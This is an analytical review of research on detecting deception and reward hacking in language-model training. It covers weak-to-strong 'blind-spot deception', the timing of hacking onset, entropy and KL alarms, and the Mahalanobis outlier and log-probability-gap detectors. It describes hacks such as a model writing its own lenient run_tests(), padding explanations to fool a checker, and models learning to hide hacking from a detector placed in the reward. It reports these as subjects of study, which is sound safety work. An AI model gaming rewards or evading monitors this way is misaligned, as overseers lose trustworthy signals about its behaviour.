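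Average log-probability also reflects how predictable the wording is. A stock phrase can score higher than an unusual sentence whether or not it is the safer reply. The two Llama models in Osooli and colleagues' experiment often favored the same reply, as one would expect if wording strongly affected their scores. When both were trained with SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF, the published variances and covariance imply a correlation of 0.93 between their confidence values.

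A low C is therefore weak evidence about what a model would write. In the test, the model scores two replies that someone else wrote, and it might never produce either of them. Chen and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with win rate, the share of a model's own replies that a judge prefers to the reference model's. Both improved early in DPO training, but later the rankings kept improving while the win rate fell. Osooli and colleagues' scores come from fixed pairs, so they are not enough to justify calling a model "confidently misaligned".

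A better measure for this purpose might subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO's implicit reward does. This would cancel much of the effect of predictable wording and show which reply training had made relatively more likely. But it would not measure how likely the trained model is to produce each reply, which determines the text users receive.

### Why HH-RLHF breaks the pattern

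Variance measures only the strong model's confidence, but blind-spot deception also depends on the weak model's. A confident error by the strong model counts as blind-spot deception only if the weak model is unsure about the same pair. If the two models are confident on the same pairs, the strong model will have few blind-spot errors even if its confidence varies widely.

The two settings in the counterexample differ in this way. The correlations below come from the published variances and covariances, and the last column gives the ratio of blind-spot deception to broad deception.

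| Setting on HH-RLHF | Variance, weak model | Variance, strong model | Correlation between the two | Share of broad deception in blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak SFT, strong RL | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.52 | 68% |
| Weak RL, strong RL | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.89 | 24% |

When both models were trained with reinforcement learning, the strong model was mostly confident where the weak model was. Under the broad definition, the weak model also confidently made about three quarters of the strong model's confident errors. A weak model with a wider spread is unsure less often. Assuming bell curves again, about 74% of the RL-trained weak model's confidence values would lie between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 87% for the SFT-trained weak model.

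Osooli and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that training the weak model differently changes where its blind spots are. This is probably the paper's most useful finding. Errors that both models share need different responses from errors that only the strong model makes, but developers can't use the strong model's variance to distinguish them. They need better labels to address the shared errors. For errors only the strong model makes, they could have a person review pairs where the strong model is confident and the weak one is not. This requires no new statistic, only both models' confidence on the same pairs.

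### Standard deviations in the wrong rows

The revised appendix lists the mean and standard deviation of the strong models' confidence, and at first these seem to contradict the main results. When both models were trained with reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the appendix reports a mean of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.117, but the variance of 0.088 in the main table implies a standard deviation of 0.297.

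The printed figures can't be right for that setting. Cantelli's inequality limits how many values can lie far below the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution:

share of values at least k below the mean ≤ s² / (s² + k²),

where s is the standard deviation. A value of 0.10 is 0.402 below the mean of 0.502. With s = 0.117, at most 7.8% of values can be that low, or about 390 of 5,000. Yet the same appendix counts 462 errors with C below 0.10 in this setting, and that count leaves out any pair where the weak model was confidently right.

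The rows are probably in reverse order within each dataset. The value 0.117 is the square root of 0.0138, the variance for the setting where both models trained with SFT. When the rows are read from bottom to top, the other standard deviations also match the main table, and mean confidence lines up with accuracy. The correlation of 0.929 is therefore unaffected, but a reader relying on the appendix alone would conclude that the most deceptive model had one of the narrowest spreads.

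Another table in the revised appendix repeats the analysis with each confidence value replaced by 1 or 0, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. This table deserves more caution because it lists a variance of 0.25489, and the variance of such values can't exceed 0.25 in a large sample. Osooli and colleagues say they do not base their main conclusions on this version.

### What remains of the warning

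Osooli and colleagues measured variance on finished models, not during training, so they could not test whether it rises before confident errors appear. Near chance accuracy, there is little reason to expect an early warning, because the same widening of the distribution that raises the variance also creates the confident errors. Both should appear at the same checkpoint.

Osooli and colleagues are more careful on this point in the revised version than in the abstract of the first. They call variance a candidate early-warning signal and say nobody has shown that acting on it reduces deception. They suggest several experiments, such as penalizing a wide spread during training or choosing checkpoints with lower variance on held-out pairs. They also describe the correlation as exploratory, since it comes from eight settings, one model family and two harmlessness datasets.

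Penalizing spread could do harm. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes an extra loss, proposed by Burns and colleagues, that strengthens a strong student model's confidence in its own predictions so that it can overrule a weak teacher's mistakes. This would tend to widen the spread of pairwise confidence by design, and a developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest variance might discard the students that had learned to overrule those mistakes.

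The best-supported result is that strong models trained with reinforcement learning had a wider spread of pairwise confidence than those trained with SFT in all four matched comparisons. Sharpening should have this effect on a measure that follows a fixed reply. However, each comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning widening the spread and how much from SFT narrowing it.

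Variance can also serve as a rough measure of overconfidence when developers already know that accuracy is near chance. A model that predicts people's preferences no better than chance should keep C close to 0.5, so a wide spread is unjustified. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model with a standard deviation of 0.297 was right on only 53% of pairs, so it was badly overconfident by this standard. But developers need human labels to establish that accuracy is near chance, and they can use those labels to count the confident errors directly.

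## Whether confidence statistics warn before a training run goes wrong

To test whether variance or any other confidence statistic changes early enough to stop a bad run, researchers need to know when the failure began. Reward hacking is suitable for this test because they can build a training task with a known flaw, count how often the model exploits it at each step, and record when the exploit becomes dominant.

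To be a useful warning, a confidence statistic must change before the harm occurs, differ between runs that go bad and runs that go well, and take little enough compute to track throughout training. It must also remain informative once developers act on it, for example by adjusting training to hold the statistic in a safe range.

### Dating the onset of hacking

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the prompt said that run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version with easier tests. A response earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed either the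 real tests or the loophole's weaker check.

The starting model's hacking rate did not determine onset. A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach the halfway mark. Onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues estimated the median onset for one set of settings from five real runs, the estimate differed from the median of five other runs by 24% on average. A lead time measured in one or two runs could therefore easily be due to chance.

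Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to give a correct, hacking or other response to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict when hacking would begin in the larger one under eight settings, with an average error of 11%. They compared it with predictions from five real runs. In one setting both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never began in any run and the final step was recorded as the onset for all of them. Excluding that setting, the average error is 13% for the simulator and 27% for the five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. So developers can forecast hacking fairly well from counts of behavior, without any confidence statistic, provided they can recognize the hack.

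The onset of reward hacking is harder to date in open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They defined onset as the step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring replies with the feature pass preset thresholds. Onset occurred in six of eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478.

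The feature generally took over earlier when it already tended to appear in good replies during the first 60 steps. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the strength of this association and the step at which the feature took over was −0.83, based on the published figures. The association is an early signal, but developers can compute it only if they know which feature to look for.

### What entropy and reward spread do at onset

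The reward in the programming experiment suggests that a fall in entropy or in reward spread comes too late to serve as a warning. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, responses that hack earn 3.5 and the rest earn 0.5, assuming all the code compiles. If a share h of the responses hack, the standard deviation of the rewards is 3√(h(1 − h)), and the entropy of the choice between hacking and not hacking is −h ln h − (1 − h) ln(1 − h).

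| Share of responses that hack | Standard deviation of reward | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Both numbers rise until half of the responses use the hack, and only then start to fall. GRPO can reinforce a hack only while responses to the same prompt earn different rewards, so the reward spread has to stay above zero while the hack is becoming more common.

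A developer could watch for a rise in entropy instead, but a model learning to solve the problem honestly would produce the same values as in the table. Averaged over a 500-token response, the full change of 0.69 is also only about 0.0014 per token, far too little to notice on a chart of average token entropy. Real hacks may be shorter or more predictable than honest answers, which could move the average much more, in a direction that depends on the hack.

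### The claim of a 30-to-100-step lead

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on Verma's own training runs, makes the most specific claim about early warning. Verma writes that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These signs are falling entropy, vanishing reward spread, more formatting errors, and spikes in update size and in KL divergence from the reference model. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and treats a KL divergence of about 0.5 as the upper limit. These thresholds are starting points, and developers should measure their own.

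The chapter that makes this claim gives no lead times for individual runs. In the guide's main example of entropy collapse, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The chart interpolates between a few logged values, so it can't show when entropy crossed 0.10. Verma also notes that the reward in such a run can stay flat and look fine, leaving no change in reward against which to measure lead time.

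The guide reports a lead time for one specific statistic, the number of search steps per question. In four runs of an agent that answers questions by searching, this number became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. That is half the shortest lead time in the general claim, and the number of search steps isn't a confidence statistic. All four runs failed, so they can't show how often the number becomes erratic in a healthy run.

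A bigger problem is that a break in the reward is the wrong event to predict, because accuracy can fall well before it. Verma's clearest case of reward hacking is a search agent that earned points for correct answers and, separately, for good search habits. Its average share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training reward climbed to about 0.50. The run didn't collapse until step 1,302, so a warning 100 steps before the collapse would have come about 200 steps after the fall in accuracy was measurable. The published timeline for this run doesn't include entropy.

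Verma also estimates that the training reward trails the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. If so, a statistic that moves 30 to 100 steps before the reward may move at the same time that ability starts to decline, or after.

The suggested entropy threshold would also set off many false alarms. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues on math problems, six of the twelve training settings described above had an entropy below 0.10, and all six more than doubled the model's accuracy. Verma also found a family of runs in which low entropy was productive, and advises reading entropy together with validation results. Reward spread can also give false alarms. In one of Verma's math runs, all the samples for each prompt earned the same reward on 70% of steps, so the loss on those steps was zero, but the model learned steadily from the rest.

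### A log-probability gap that tracks quality

Very few published runs, if any, seem to log entropy, calibration or the spread of confidence and also record when reward hacking began. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each reply against a list of criteria. In each subject, one run used a weak checker and another used a strong one. A panel of three stronger models rescored the replies, but its scores were not used in training.

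With the weak checkers, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. In the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. That model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

To detect this without the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria into the prompt and sampled ten replies to each of 300 questions. They then computed

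Δ = average of [ ℓ(reply, without the criteria) − ℓ(reply, with the criteria) ],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a reply averages −0.35 with the criteria in the prompt and −0.50 without them, its contribution is −0.15. As Δ approaches zero, the model writes much the same replies whether or not it can see the criteria, which suggests that it has learned to meet them.

In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Δ peaked partway through training in the two bad runs, which used weak checkers, and was still rising at the end of the two good runs, which used strong ones. The training reward didn't distinguish the bad runs from the good ones, since it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

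The evidence on timing is weaker. Δ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, possibly later. Developers also can't recognize a peak until the next few values are lower. Δ therefore looks useful for choosing where to stop, but these runs don't show that it moves before quality does. Four runs are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Other experiments tracked the true reward but no confidence statistic. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision and score every sampled explanation. One flawed checker didn't penalize irrelevant facts, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. The checker's score reached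 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of facts cited per explanation moved outside the range seen in unhacked runs within the first third of training, although the explanations were a normal length.

Another checker scored only whether the model named the right decision, which it nearly always did, so reward spread was zero on 137 of 150 steps. The true score fell only to 0.714, a change within measurement error. An alarm for low reward spread would have gone off almost at once, though the run had merely stopped learning.

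Before training any model, Arunkumar and colleagues predicted which of these failures would occur. They gave each checker pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. They also noted whether its scores were generally too high and ran a short pilot to see how often the reward reached its maximum. These measurements predicted the type of failure, but the size of the damage did not replicate across setups.

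In image generation, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) tested average reward, reward spread and KL divergence as detectors of reward hacking and found all three inadequate. Human experts judged that the hacking began at step 200. Reward statistics differed so much between prompts that the mix of prompts at each step could hide a change. KL divergence spiked when the images collapsed, but it couldn't be used to identify which of several rewards was responsible.

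### Distance from earlier behavior

KL divergence adds up changes in probability over all tokens. It can therefore miss a hack that takes only a small change, such as a flattering tone, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. A large total can also come from useful learning.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in a space chosen to matter more. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a list of numbers, s, that keeps what helps predict human preferences and discards the rest. They compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for replies from the SFT model, then measure how far a new reply lies from them:

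D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where SFT replies vary little. Suppose s has two independent components, and SFT replies have a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A reply that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first component has a distance of 1, while a reply that differs by 2 in only the second has a distance of 4. If both components are normally distributed, about 61% of SFT replies have a larger distance than the first reply, but only 0.03% have a larger distance than the second.

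Miao and colleagues flag a reply when a distance at least that large would have less than a 1% chance under the bell-curve assumption, and their outlier statistic is the share of replies flagged. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, replies that GPT-4 had labeled as hacked lay much further out than normal replies from either the SFT model or the RLHF model. The pattern did not appear with a standard reward model, so developers would have to train this special kind to use the statistic.

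A reply's distance from typical replies can vary independently of the model's confidence. A model can be nearly certain of an ordinary reply, or write a strange one while many alternatives remain likely. The share of outlier replies is probably a better sign of hacking than entropy is, because the researchers checked it against labeled examples. However, it counts replies that are already unusual, so it measures hacking that is already under way. It could serve as an early warning only if it picked up hacked replies while they were still rare.

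### Emergent misalignment as a harder test

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow task. It is a harder test than reward hacking because the failure shows up on questions outside the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' training loss on the narrow task with their alignment scores on broader questions. They also tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that behaved better on the broad questions at a similar or lower training loss.

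The model's internal activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow training began, predicted how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. These activations, which are not a confidence statistic, help identify the questions at risk of misaligned answers, but not the training step at which behavior changes.

Entropy on the training samples seems a poor warning sign, since the model may be doing what the narrow task requires. A more direct test would measure, at every checkpoint, pairwise preference confidence on a fixed set of safety questions and how aligned the model's own answers to broader questions are. If confidence in the unsafe replies rose while the model's own answers were still acceptable, that would be a real warning.

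### How often an alarm would be right

An alarm can detect most bad training runs and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 runs go bad, and the alarm goes off in 90% of the bad runs and 60% of the good ones. On average, that gives 4.5 correct alarms and 57 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance that a run is bad only from 5% to about 7%.

The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the rate of false alarms.

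| Good runs that set off the alarm | Alarms per 100 runs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.5 | 7% |
| 20% | 23.5 | 19% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 49% |
| 1% | 5.5 | 83% |

A false-alarm rate of 60% is plausible for entropy, which falls in most successful runs. Checking a statistic at every step makes false alarms more likely. A healthy run with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each of 1,000 independent steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. Verma's rule of waiting for about ten consecutive low readings filters out brief dips, but it doesn't prevent false alarms when entropy falls and stays low in a healthy run.

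A weak alarm can still save work if developers use it only to choose which runs to examine more closely. In the invented example, they would examine about 62 runs instead of 100 and still catch 90% of the bad ones. Stopping every run that set off the alarm would throw away 57 good runs.

### What the statistics cost

Entropy takes the least extra compute of the confidence statistics because training already computes the probabilities it needs. Pairwise preference confidence needs a forward pass for each reply, in which the model processes the whole text at once. Sample agreement takes much more compute because the model has to generate new replies token by token. The table assumes a test set of 500 prompts, except for the gap used by Mahmoud and colleagues, which is listed with its published settings.

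| Statistic | Extra work per checkpoint | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Almost none | Nothing |
| Pairwise preference confidence | 1,000 forward passes | Pairs of replies with a known preference |
| Sample agreement, ten samples | 5,000 new replies | A way to match answers |
| Log-probability gap | 3,000 new replies, each scored again without the criteria | Written criteria |
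| InfoRM outlier share | Little during RLHF with InfoRM | A specially trained reward model |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | 500 new replies | Right answers |

GRPO already draws several samples per prompt, so measuring their agreement on the training prompts takes almost no extra computation when a program can extract the final answers. This measure stops being informative once all the samples agree.

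The last row, testing accuracy on 500 questions, is the baseline for judging the other measures. It takes a tenth of the sampling that agreement does, and it measures the harm directly. By Verma's figures, it is accurate to within about 4.4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. That would usually be enough to detect a drop like the search agent's, from 26.8% to 19.9%. Confidence statistics are therefore most valuable when developers don't have the right answers or can't recognize the hack, but the statistics are also hardest to validate in those cases.

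### When developers control the statistic

Many developers monitor entropy and also adjust training to keep it from falling. Jin and colleagues, for example, used an adjustable bonus to hold it near its starting level of about 0.37. If the bonus works, it keeps entropy near 0.37 whether the run is healthy or the model is hacking its reward, so an alarm set at 0.10 never goes off.

A model can also meet an entropy target without keeping any useful alternatives open. It might use the same hack in every response and vary only the wording or variable names. One of Verma's runs used Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates to a few tokens to protect entropy. The run did well early on, but its response length still collapsed later.

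The size of the entropy bonus recovers some of the information lost when a controller holds entropy at 0.37. If the bonus has to keep growing to hold entropy there, training is pushing harder toward certainty, and developers can log the bonus without extra computation. But training pushes toward certainty in good runs too, so warnings based on the bonus would again include false alarms.

The same problem affects InfoRM's distance. Miao and colleagues also use it as a penalty, subtracting γD from the reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. This improved the models' replies according to GPT-4, so it may well be worth doing. But the penalty also favors hacks that stay close to SFT behavior, which the outlier share would miss. Deng and colleagues similarly warn that if a hack detector is added to the reward, models may learn to hide the hacking from it.

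Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the statistic out of the reward and using it only to decide when to pause and inspect a run. If they do train on the statistic, they need a separate check that training doesn't influence, such as a held-out test or a person reading samples.
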